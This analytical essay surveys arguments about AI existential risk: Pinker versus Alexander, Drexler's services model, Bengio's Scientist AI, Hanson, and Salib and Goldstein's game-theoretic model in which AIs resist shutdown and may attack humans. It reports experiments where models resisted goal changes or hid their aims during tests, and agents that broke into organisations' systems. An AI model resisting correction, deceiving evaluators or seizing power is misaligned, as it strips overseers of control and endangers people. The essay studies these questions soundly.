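Pinker opens the November essay with a passage from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander helped write. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then, for about three months, it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. The story depends on all four assumptions. Someone who expects inventions to spread slowly will doubt the three-month timeline, since electrification took far longer and involved fewer factories.

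Pinker makes fun of the dates, remarking that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year, is only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the killing in the passage he quotes happens in 2030.

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. These figures are far below MIRI's. The calculation that put each of the four assumptions above 0.97 for MIRI gives only about 0.67 to 0.76 for Alexander, so he can take each of the critics' doubts quite seriously and still be alarmed. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points," according to Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire written in Rand's voice.

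Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a more general complaint that Pinker made that year. He said that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and then build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding "one dubious assumption after another." This objection is fair if the links in the chain are weak and independent. MIRI's members think theirs are neither, so Pinker also needs an objection to the concept of intelligence that connects the links.

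### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In his letter, Pinker objects that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

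Pinker's own research may partly explain this. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a sympathetic blog post, mentions his long study of regular and irregular verbs, which deals with how particular mental mechanisms work. Someone who has spent years studying such mechanisms is perhaps less likely than most to think of the mind as a single general-purpose ability.

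Alexander replies that his argument needs only the everyday sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the series will at some point pass human beings. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to think it will do so at any particular point, such as just below the human level.

He also reminds Pinker of their earlier arguments. In 2022 the two men took part in a long email exchange about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Scott Aaronson (2022), in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, recalls that Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, the psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies there would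 be if someone put two on a table and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 no longer made them. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

Alexander's record here is much better than Pinker's, but it consists of forecasts about capability, which support the stated premise that AI will be smarter than people. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of them, because they expect the delays to come later, when people try to use what the laboratories have made.

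Alexander defends the idea of a single scale by appealing to psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a single number called *g*, the basis of IQ tests. He says researchers have found something like *g* in rats. Reader, Hager and Laland found a general factor across primate species, and MacLean and colleagues extended a similar finding to birds. Alexander thinks the factor might be a simple function of the number of neurons.

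For AI he relies on a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores, on tests that range from grammar and trivia to software engineering. A statistician who applied this figure to one typical benchmark, with everything in standard units, could write

score = 0.89 × general factor + 0.45 × everything specific to that benchmark.

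The squares of the two coefficients, about 0.8 and 0.2, are the shares of variance that each part explains. If both parts follow a bell curve and two models' general factors differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the weaker model will beat the stronger one on a given benchmark about 36% of the time. This falls to about 8% for a difference of one standard deviation, and to about one in 90,000 for a difference of three. A single number is therefore an excellent guide when comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-6, but a poor one for rival models released in the same month.

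A shared factor can reflect a common cause rather than a single ability inside the machine. Among children between five and fifteen, height, vocabulary and running speed rise together, and one factor, mostly age, would explain much of the variation in all three. Newer AI models likewise tend to have more parameters and more training data, which might improve many separate skills at once. This would not trouble Alexander, who also thinks that intelligence in AI is a function of size and training data. But it means that the skills will rise together only as long as their common causes keep increasing, and only where those causes help.

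It also complicates comparisons between AI and people. Models that are better at translation than other models are usually better at sonnets too, but a model can write sonnets better than most people and still fail at something any child can do. Alexander concedes that AI is currently uneven in this way, but answers that if it keeps improving, it should eventually overtake people even at the things it is relatively bad at. This is sound if every relevant skill keeps improving until it passes the human level. It is still an open question whether that will happen for skills that depend on experience with physical things or on people's cooperation.

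Richard Hanania, who has written about diminishing returns to intelligence, made a different suggestion to Pinker in an email exchange. He thought critics of IQ tests have made so many ridiculous objections to *g* that its defenders may have come to see intelligence as a single linear scale running across all species and on to machines. This might well explain why some people believe in such a scale, but it is not a reason to think they are wrong.

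Alexander argues that words like "big" and "smart" are ambiguous in close cases but clear in extreme ones, as when we say a cruise ship is bigger than a person. His last example is a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, a snake may be dozens of feet long but only a few inches high, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it.

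This seems to me to be a

 good answer to anyone who says that minds cannot be ranked at all. It gives Alexander a usable ordering, with GPT-6 above GPT-2 and, if progress continues, some later model above every human being.

### From an ordering of minds to control over events

The power assumption requires more than AI being smarter than people. A cruise ship is bigger than its captain, but the captain still steers it. Chimpanzees are smarter than mice, but chimpanzees are endangered and mice live almost everywhere that people do. Humans are the only species whose intelligence has clearly given it control over the rest, and that took large groups and many thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. It is hard to tell from these cases how big the gap in intelligence must be before the smarter side reliably wins, or how long winning takes. Alexander's argument about progress leveling off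 doesn't answer this, because if nobody knows where the ceiling is, it could be slightly above the best human minds or far above them.

The reply about rankings also does not refute Pinker's remark about observation and experiment. A model can answer a trivia question or repair software without waiting for cells to grow. Developing a new weapon or a new kind of factory may require waiting for experiments, and a high score on the first sort of task is weak evidence about how much of that waiting a smarter mind could avoid. MIRI thinks such a mind could avoid most of it. Pinker's principle does not refute this, since a mind can be limited by experiment and still need far fewer experiments than people do.

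Pinker and Alexander are closer on adaptation than the tone of their letters suggests. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Robbins's fictional Ayn Rand complains that both men call the machine dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it.

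Pinker also admits in the same report that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. The second admission matters more for his position, because institutions keep a technology within ordinary limits by refusing to use it or by delaying it until they have tested it. If companies skip the tests, the slow spread of inventions protects people less than it did with electricity. Pinker can reply that recklessness is a reason for the stronger oversight he recommends, but that is a proposal, and the adaptation assumption is about what people will actually do.

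Pinker has another objection, which would hold even if intelligence did become power and people were slow to react. He thinks people who propose scenarios like the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that uses up humanity's resources and finally our bodies to make paperclips, confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. The AI in Alexander's scenario kills people because they impede its expansion, so it does not obviously have that desire. Whether a very capable system would have any aim that people impede is a question about the conflict assumption.

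## The view that very capable AI need not be an enemy

Several researchers who expect much more from AI than Pinker does also separate intelligence from the desire to dominate, and they argue the point in detail. Some doubt the agency assumption because they think people can have all the abilities of a superintelligence without building anything that has goals of its own. Others expect AI systems to have goals, even ones nobody intended, but doubt the conflict assumption because they do not think this has to end in a war.

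### Intelligence as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, proposes an alternative to the single superintelligent agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He complains that studies of superintelligence usually model AI as the mind of a rational agent, based on an idealized model of human decision makers. He prefers to view AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks, or in his terms provide services.

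Research and development also consists of tasks, so engineers can automate it. AI tools then help to build better AI tools, and progress speeds up without any machine rewriting itself. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of systems that together can do practically any task, including developing new services on request. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, he wrote that the comprehensive range of services in CAIS provides the generality that the G stands for in AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

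Suppose a hospital wants a drug for a rare disease. One AI service reads the literature, another proposes molecules, a third predicts side effects, and doctors choose among the results. Each service may be far better at its task than any person, but it stops when it has delivered its answer. No service needs to pursue the patients' health, or its own survival, over the following years.

This view conflicts with MIRI's at several points. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the theorem that an agent which wastes no opportunities acts as if it had a utility function. Drexler answers that trivial agents can satisfy the theorem's conditions. For example, a translation program might rank its possible outputs only by how faithfully they translate the current sentence, and ignore everything else. It would be rational in the theorem's sense but have no reason to acquire another data center. He adds that a system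 made of rational agents need not maximize any utility function as a whole.

Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If a superintelligence can have almost any goal, it can have a small one, such as finishing a bridge design by Friday on the computers provided, and then it has little reason to acquire more computers. The knot cataloguer was an accident of training, but he thinks engineers can set bounded goals on purpose and that such goals are enough for comprehensive services.

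Drexler describes the framework in his slides as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive." He thinks AI development already works this way and can continue to do so up to superintelligent services, and he recommends that developers keep to the pattern. He also claims in a chapter title that AGI agents offer no compelling value, which is a forecast about what people will bother to build.

He does not predict that the result will be safe. Another chapter lists "ample risks": criminals could use the services, companies could make addictive products with them, and somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. He says the conditions for preventing agent-like behavior from emerging need further study. But he expects such an agent to arrive in a world that already has superintelligent-level capabilities. Soares's dismissal of narrow systems assumes that the agent will come first, or at least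 that it will soon surpass the services.

Drexler finished the report a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, he thought his abstract model still fit reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. A single network now translates, writes software and answers medical questions. That is evidence against a world of separate narrow products, but weaker evidence against the rest of his model, because a system with broad knowledge can still do one bounded job at a time.

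### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), are much less sure that developers will stay away from agents. They observe that the leading companies are increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan, act and pursue goals across almost all tasks that people can perform. They also think current training methods could give such agents goals that nobody specified, including self-preservation. They want an alternative because they favor taking precautions before the danger is certain.

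The proposed Scientist AI would not act. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. If the evidence is consistent with two theories, the answer should reflect both, so that a researcher asking about a compound learns how likely it is to be toxic.

The Scientist AI could speed up research, including work on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and the operators could block the action if that chance was above a limit they had set.

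Bengio and colleagues make this proposal because they take the conclusion of the one-line argument seriously, though it is sometimes counted as a reason to doubt that argument. They claim that AI can be very capable without agency, but not that companies will build it that way. The guardrail they propose would be pointless if they expected everyone to stop building agents.

### People with tools against a machine with plans

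In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals of its own, so their argument does not depend on preventing such agents. They argued that people would have powerful AI too by then, and that the machine would have to defeat a humanity equipped with tools that write software, design proteins and find security holes.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a won chess game, a bridge design or a program that passes its tests. Running a company for a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals, because nobody can say with confidence whether the strategy is good until someone has tried it. AI with short-term goals includes systems that drive cars and trade stocks, so it is a broader category than Bengio's Scientist AI.

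They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive advised by AI and employing AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little advantage, if any, because events become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Weather forecasters with large computer models do much better than simple rules over the next few days, but beyond a few weeks they do hardly better than someone who knows the average for the season. If business and politics are similar, a brilliant strategist can predict distant events little better than an ordinary one.

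Barak and Edelman's second argument is about training. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts at a 100-step task will avoid every dead end, but only about 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step task will. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on short tasks, and Barak and Edelman see little reason for long-term goals to emerge from such training.

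Their example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word of human text. A model that maximized its total score over a long passage of its own writing might print "blah" endlessly. It would score badly at first, but after about ten repetitions the next "blah" would be easy to predict. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training never rewarded accepting a lower score now to get higher scores later.

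Barak and Edelman acknowledge that training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident. They think preventing this would be easier than choosing the right goals for a system that is meant to have long-term ones. Sabien's point about selection casts some doubt on this, since a system with almost any long-term goal could do well on short tests in order to be deployed.

Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence is also out of date. In 2022 they could say that the most exciting progress in AI had mostly come without reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding a system for the results of its actions. Developers have since used that method to train reasoning models on long chains of steps. Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army test scores as evidence that chief executives and politicians need less cognitive skill than doctors and engineers. Like Patel's comparison of presidents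 with physicists, these scores cover only the range of human ability.

One of their own footnotes counts against the firm with the human boss. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs improved sharply around the time of DeepMind's AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. Chess is far more predictable than politics, so the example is not conclusive, but it shows that a human working with a machine can lose their advantage over the machine alone within a few years.

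A hostile AI might not need a ten-year plan. It could use its advantage in short tasks to break into computer networks this week, copy itself, and then decide what to do next. Barak and Edelman would answer that defenders with equally good tools could secure the networks first, for example with software mathematically proven to resist certain attacks. The dispute then shifts from whether AI will have goals to whether attackers or defenders will have better tools, more computers and an earlier start, a question that belongs to the power assumption.

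They forecast that the vast majority of AI's power will come from short-term systems. They say they have not proved their claims and only think them more likely true than false.

### What customers pay for

Linch objects to such proposals that armies and companies will pay for systems that act. This objection has some force against proposals for a machine that only answers questions, but less against those of Drexler or Barak and Edelman, which allow services to act. For example, a program can drive a delivery van all day without needing a goal that lasts beyond the route.

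Customers may, however, want to hand over longer jobs. Someone who now asks an AI for a piece of software could next ask for a finished product, and then for a business that earns money. Each step saves the wages of the people who used to connect the pieces and decide what came next. Keeping a business profitable despite price wars and lawsuits is the kind of persistent goal Soares had in mind when he linked long projects to wanting things.

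Drexler expects the competitive pressure to hand decisions to machines to weaken at the top of an organization. Tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance or automated trading, often have to be made too quickly for people. But a board of directors can hear a machine's advice on strategy and still decide for itself without losing much time, so competition gives it little incentive to give up the decision. That seems right for a board that wants to keep control and has competitors who do the same, but it is less clear for a small company whose owner would rather not make the decisions.

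Bengio and colleagues report that the companies have turned toward agents. This counts against Drexler's forecast that agents would offer no compelling value, but it doesn't refute his claim that services could do the same work. Goal-directedness also comes in degrees, and a product its maker calls an agent may be more like the van driver than the stubborn businessman.

### Different goals under one law

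Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is willing to assume that machines will have goals and that some of those goals will differ from ours. He thinks people should ask much the same questions about machines as they would about a country they had to move to. A person choosing a new country asks whether she can earn a living there, what she can buy, and whether the law will protect her from robbery. She does not usually consult a survey of its inhabitants' deepest values.

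While AI is only somewhat more capable than people, he expects both sides to gain from working together. Later, people may have little work to offer, but they could live off their property, as retirees do. The machines would need law to settle disputes among themselves. If the same law protected human property, the machines would have a reason to respect that property, because a machine that helped to rob people would weaken the rules that protected it from other machines.

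Hanson also regards AI systems as a kind of descendant that carries on much of our culture, because people build them, train them on what people have written and put them to work in a human economy. He points out that our biological descendants may also come to hold values that would appall us, as many of ours would have appalled our ancestors, and that we don't usually call that a catastrophe.

History gives this hope some support and some reason for doubt. Retirees are mostly safe, but they can vote, they have children who work, and younger people expect to be old one day. Machines might have no such ties to us. European settlers in North America kept a fairly strict law of property among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there. Excluding those people did not make the settlers' law collapse, and a culture inherited from us would include that precedent too.

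The law already handles some very powerful non-human parties. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that people often grant personhood to corporations and sovereign states, which helps them coexist with agents much more powerful than any individual. The comparison is imperfect, since a corporation needs people to do its work and a state needs them to obey it. Ward also points out that a self-aware AI might reflect on its goals and change them. It could become friendlier, or abandon the aims that had made a peaceful arrangement attractive.

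### When striking first is each side's best choice

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that today's law pushes people and AI toward a catastrophic conflict, and that changing the law could push them away from it.

The law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. Suppose the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%. A replacement with 80% overlap would be worth much more, so the company has a reason to switch the old system off. Because of instrumental convergence, a system that can plan has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and the government will probably take the company's side, so the system has a reason to disable them as well.

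Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining the AIs counts as an attack by humans. Each cell below lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
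| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring the humans. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases. The same reasoning applies to humans, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise without hatred on either side.

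The dilemma depends on how the figures rank, not on their exact values. It assumes that a side gains more from a surprise attack than from peace. If an attack brought only 2,500, a side that expected the other to keep the peace would do best to keep it too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, but they choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

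Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help much, because they already expect people to shut them down. A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right moves 1,500 points from humans to the AIs when humans exploit AIs that do not fight back. The AIs then get 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get from mutual war. Humans get 3,500 for exploiting them, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving them alone. This avoids war, although the AIs still spend most of their time on work they did not choose.

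But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack had brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could produce peace. The AIs would obey only if they received more than 1,000, which would leave humans with less than 2,999, and humans would do better by ignoring the AIs. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every unit the right gives them comes from humans.

### How contracts can make peace pay

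Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract never to fight, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small agreements. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use for its own purposes.

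In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, it would be a small prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer who took the goods and refused to pay would get 5 and the seller would get nothing. A court makes the cheating buyer pay damages, which leaves the buyer with only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

A gain of 3 looks negligible beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, and trade can go on. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade for longer than that, the large game becomes:

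| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to keep trading. Self-interest is reason enough, so neither side has to adopt the other's goals.

The result depends on how long each side expects the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would in general only mean that more exchanges were needed. That is too quick. Suppose each exchange has a probability *d* of being the last. The expected total from trading is then

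3 / *d*,

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.0006, or about one in 1,667. If the probability is one in 1,000, the expected total is only 3,000, and a successful attack pays more however patient the trader is. An economy with billions of small contracts might well meet the condition, since the chance that any particular contract is the last would be tiny.

A known final date is worse, because nobody has a reason to protect future trade on the last day, so both sides would attack then. Each side can foresee this and would do better to attack the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the start. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that the game has no fixed end. An AI that knew its owner planned to replace it next spring would face a known end, so the legal protection would have to cover old systems as well as new ones.

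Even in the improved game, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that is certain of being attacked gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so peace depends on trust. Let *V* be the value of continued trade to each side and *p* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is the better choice only if

(1 − *p*)*V* > 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*).

If *V* is 10,000, a side should keep trading unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above five in six. If *V* is 6,000, that threshold falls to one in two. At 5,001, just past the break-even point, a side should start the war if it thinks the chance is above about one in a thousand. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights openly would itself help, because it would signal that people intend to trade.

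Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when the First World War began, and Salib and Goldstein mention that war as a possible case of attacking a rising power before it grows too strong.

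### When the bargain stops holding

In all of these cases, the parties could hurt each other or had something the other wanted. A bargain between people and AI holds only while at least one of these is true. Salib and Goldstein agree that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible."

To show how the threat of harm sustains a bargain, they start with two evenly matched sides. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side would have a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each side 40% plus part of the 20% that war would have destroyed.

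People would get a worse deal from a stronger AI. If the AI would win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 2% of the total, it can expect about 97% from fighting and people can expect about 1%. Both sides could still do better with a peaceful deal, but people would get only between 1% and 3%. As the AI's victory becomes more certain and war becomes less destructive, the share it has a reason to leave them shrinks toward zero. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that people could keep war damaging to the AI with a system that would destroy whatever it values if it took over, like the automatic nuclear response that Russia is said to have.

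People might also remain useful to a very capable AI. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she should still hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. An AI that is better than people at everything could hire them for the same reason, if its time, or whatever else it is short of, is worth more elsewhere.

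MIRI's answer was that people stopped trading with horses. Salib and Goldstein say that whether AI would stop trading with us depends on which resource it is short of. An AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers may pay people to maintain its servers if it is short of computer chips, since people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it does best to take the power stations and let the workers starve, because it could make better use of the energy they consume. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem by inventing fusion reactors. It might, but their hope depends on a guess about which resource would run short next.

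They restrict their argument to systems of moderate power, roughly at human level with a wide margin on either side. To keep AIs in that range for longer, they would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves, or hide what they are doing. Their peace therefore depends heavily on the power assumption being false, at least for a time. MIRI expects AI to pass through the moderate range and keep going, so it could accept their entire analysis of the game and still predict that people will lose in the end.

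Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law and warn that legal change is slow. If legislatures leave the law as it is, their own model predicts a war.

### Critics who think AI can already be steered

Some well-known optimists belong in neither camp, because they reject the argument's stated premise that we cannot steer the minds we are building. In an October 2023 debate, which Liron Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Quintin Pope, a researcher then finishing a doctorate at Oregon State University, said that people had probably "basically solved" alignment a couple of years earlier. He credited two training methods. In one, a model learns to imitate examples of good behavior written by people. In the other, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely.

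Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, has argued alongside him that AI should be easier to control than people. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and their training methods do so automatically, whereas parents and governments cannot look inside a person's brain and adjust each connection until the person behaves well.

Shapira objected that Pope was more optimistic than OpenAI. He compared Pope to someone who surveyed the Earth a million years ago, saw fish adapted to swimming and beavers adapted to building dams, and concluded that no species would ever go to the Moon. Pope replied that he would not have made that mistake. He allowed that unknown facts about machine learning could mean that alignment is very hard, but he thought it was more likely to be pretty easy.

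Access to every number in a network is a real advantage, but it isn't the same as knowing what the numbers do. Pope was also speaking before some of the evidence that Salib and Goldstein cite, including experiments from late 2024 in which models resisted attempts to change their goals or hid their aims during tests. He spoke well before 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of real organizations. None of this shows that his methods will fail on more capable systems, but it makes "solved" hard to defend.

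If Pope and Belrose are right, the one-line argument fails at its second premise, that people cannot steer AI. They can still accept that AI will be a very powerful agent, and even that an unsteered system would be deadly. Hanson, Salib and Goldstein can suppose that steering fails and still hope for peace. An experiment that shows a model resisting its developers is therefore evidence against Pope's view, but Salib and Goldstein's game already assumes such resistance.

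## Whether capability brings goal-directed agency

Salib and Goldstein's game requires two players that each have goals. The agency assumption is that highly capable AI systems will pursue goals across many situations. But a system can pursue a goal weakly or relentlessly, and only some degrees of pursuit would make it dangerous.

### From the thermostat to the maximizer

Katja Grace of AI Impacts places goal-directed systems on a range that starts with a thermostat. A slightly better thermostat has a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and an even better one also controls the windows. A system much further along takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including renovating the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a vast mining empire. The range ends with the utility maximizer, which always takes the action that scores highest on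 its utility function, given its beliefs.

No physical system can reach that end, because the calculation is too hard. Grace therefore uses "pseudo-agent" for every real system that pushes toward a goal, including people. Some are "weak pseudo-agents," which make an outcome much more likely without seeking out every route to it. Her example is a machine with a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north if its body is in the hallway, or raising its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. With enough good reflexes, it could reliably tidy a house. But it would not discover a strange new way to keep the house tidy, such as locking the family out, and none of its reflexes would lead it to make itself more single-minded.

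Instrumental convergence applies much less to a weak pseudo-agent. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it. A weak pseudo-agent for redness would paint the objects in front of it without going on to compete for power stations.

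So the argument requires systems that keep looking for new ways to reach their goals, well beyond those their training covered, but they need not be perfect maximizers. Grace thinks people may not be very close to being perfect maximizers, yet are already enough like them to be alarming. Nobody has worked out how close a superhuman system would have to be to cause a disaster, or how strongly anything pushes systems in that direction.

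### The kind of agency that buyers want

One such push comes from the market, because a buyer who can give a machine an objective does not have to work out the steps. Linch's factory owner wants this, and Grace agrees that it is worth money. But she points out that the one-line argument also implies a reason for buyers to want only limited agency. If a near-maximizer with a slightly wrong goal tends to produce terrible results, it should also produce many smaller unpleasant surprises, which customers will not want either. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Markets may therefore reward much less agency than it would take to make most goals dangerous.

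Grace adds that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people. Her reasoning also assumes that the small surprises will come early enough for buyers to learn from them. A system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would give them no warning.

In 2022 she described how the world might look if she was right. In one version, AI systems make films, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast as a person in the job would, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way. In another, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change anything. The second version now fits poorly. Linch mentions Claude Code, an Anthropic product that carries out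 programming projects on its own. The first version fits better. Linch wrote in February 2026 that AIs were not very goal-oriented compared with people, or even with many animals, though much more so than two years earlier.

### How a money pump works

Pressure toward goal-directedness is also supposed to come from inside the system. According to the *coherence argument*, an agent with contradictory preferences will end up worse off by its own standards, so a clever agent will fix them until it behaves like a utility maximizer.

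Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. It will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one it likes better. It starts with a pear and $10.

1. A trader offers an orange for the pear and a penny, and the agent accepts.
2. The trader offers an apple for the orange and a penny, and the agent accepts.
3. The trader offers the original pear for the apple and a penny, and the agent accepts.

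The agent now has the pear it began with and $9.97. After 333 rounds it has the pear and one cent. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to satisfy

U(apple) > U(orange) > U(pear) > U(apple),

which makes a number greater than itself. If an agent can rank a finite list of outcomes without such a cycle, each outcome can have a number, and no trader can lead the agent around in this way.

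The money pump proves that something is wrong with cyclic preferences, but it is a weak basis for predicting how machines will behave. An agent with such preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right trades. Each trade also looks like an improvement to the agent at the time, so the agent must judge the whole sequence to see a problem.

Even then, it may botch the repair. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it ranks oranges above pears when it compares them directly, but below pears when it compares each with apples. To fix this, it decides to value oranges and pears equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to oranges, but likes oranges as much as pears. A trader can swap the agent's pear for an orange at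 no charge, then charge a penny to swap the orange for an apple and another to swap the apple for a pear. The agent loses two cents a round instead of three, but it will still go broke. Grace guesses that such repairs are rarer than useful ones.

If every repair works, the resulting agent has a consistent utility function, but so does Drexler's translation program. The argument gives some reason to expect fewer contradictions in a system that reflects on its own choices, but it doesn't establish how quickly they would disappear or how ambitious the resulting agent would be.

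### What longer tasks show

The best-known measurement of how long a task AI systems can complete comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks to estimate each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

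Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and has people do the tasks to find out how long they take. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *k* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and, for illustration, *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

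The horizon rose from a few minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A software task that takes an expert two working days involves many setbacks, such as failed tests, a library that lacks a needed function, or an early decision that was wrong. A model that finishes anyway has kept working toward the same goal, which is what Soares meant by wanting in the behaviorist sense. Such a model would also be hard to describe as a list of reflexes, unless the reflexes included something very like planning. METR's figures therefore support his prediction that persistence and the ability to complete long projects would arrive together.

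But METR chose the target by giving the model a written task, and the run ended when the task did. The time horizon does not measure whether a model carries a goal from one run to the next, would rather do a different job, or would object to stopping, so a system with no goals of its own and a system with a secret plan could have the same horizon. It doesn't measure how long the model worked either, since the hours are the time the task takes a human. Some of the persistence also comes from the scaffold, the ordinary software that reports the result of each action to the model and prompts it for the next.

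### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

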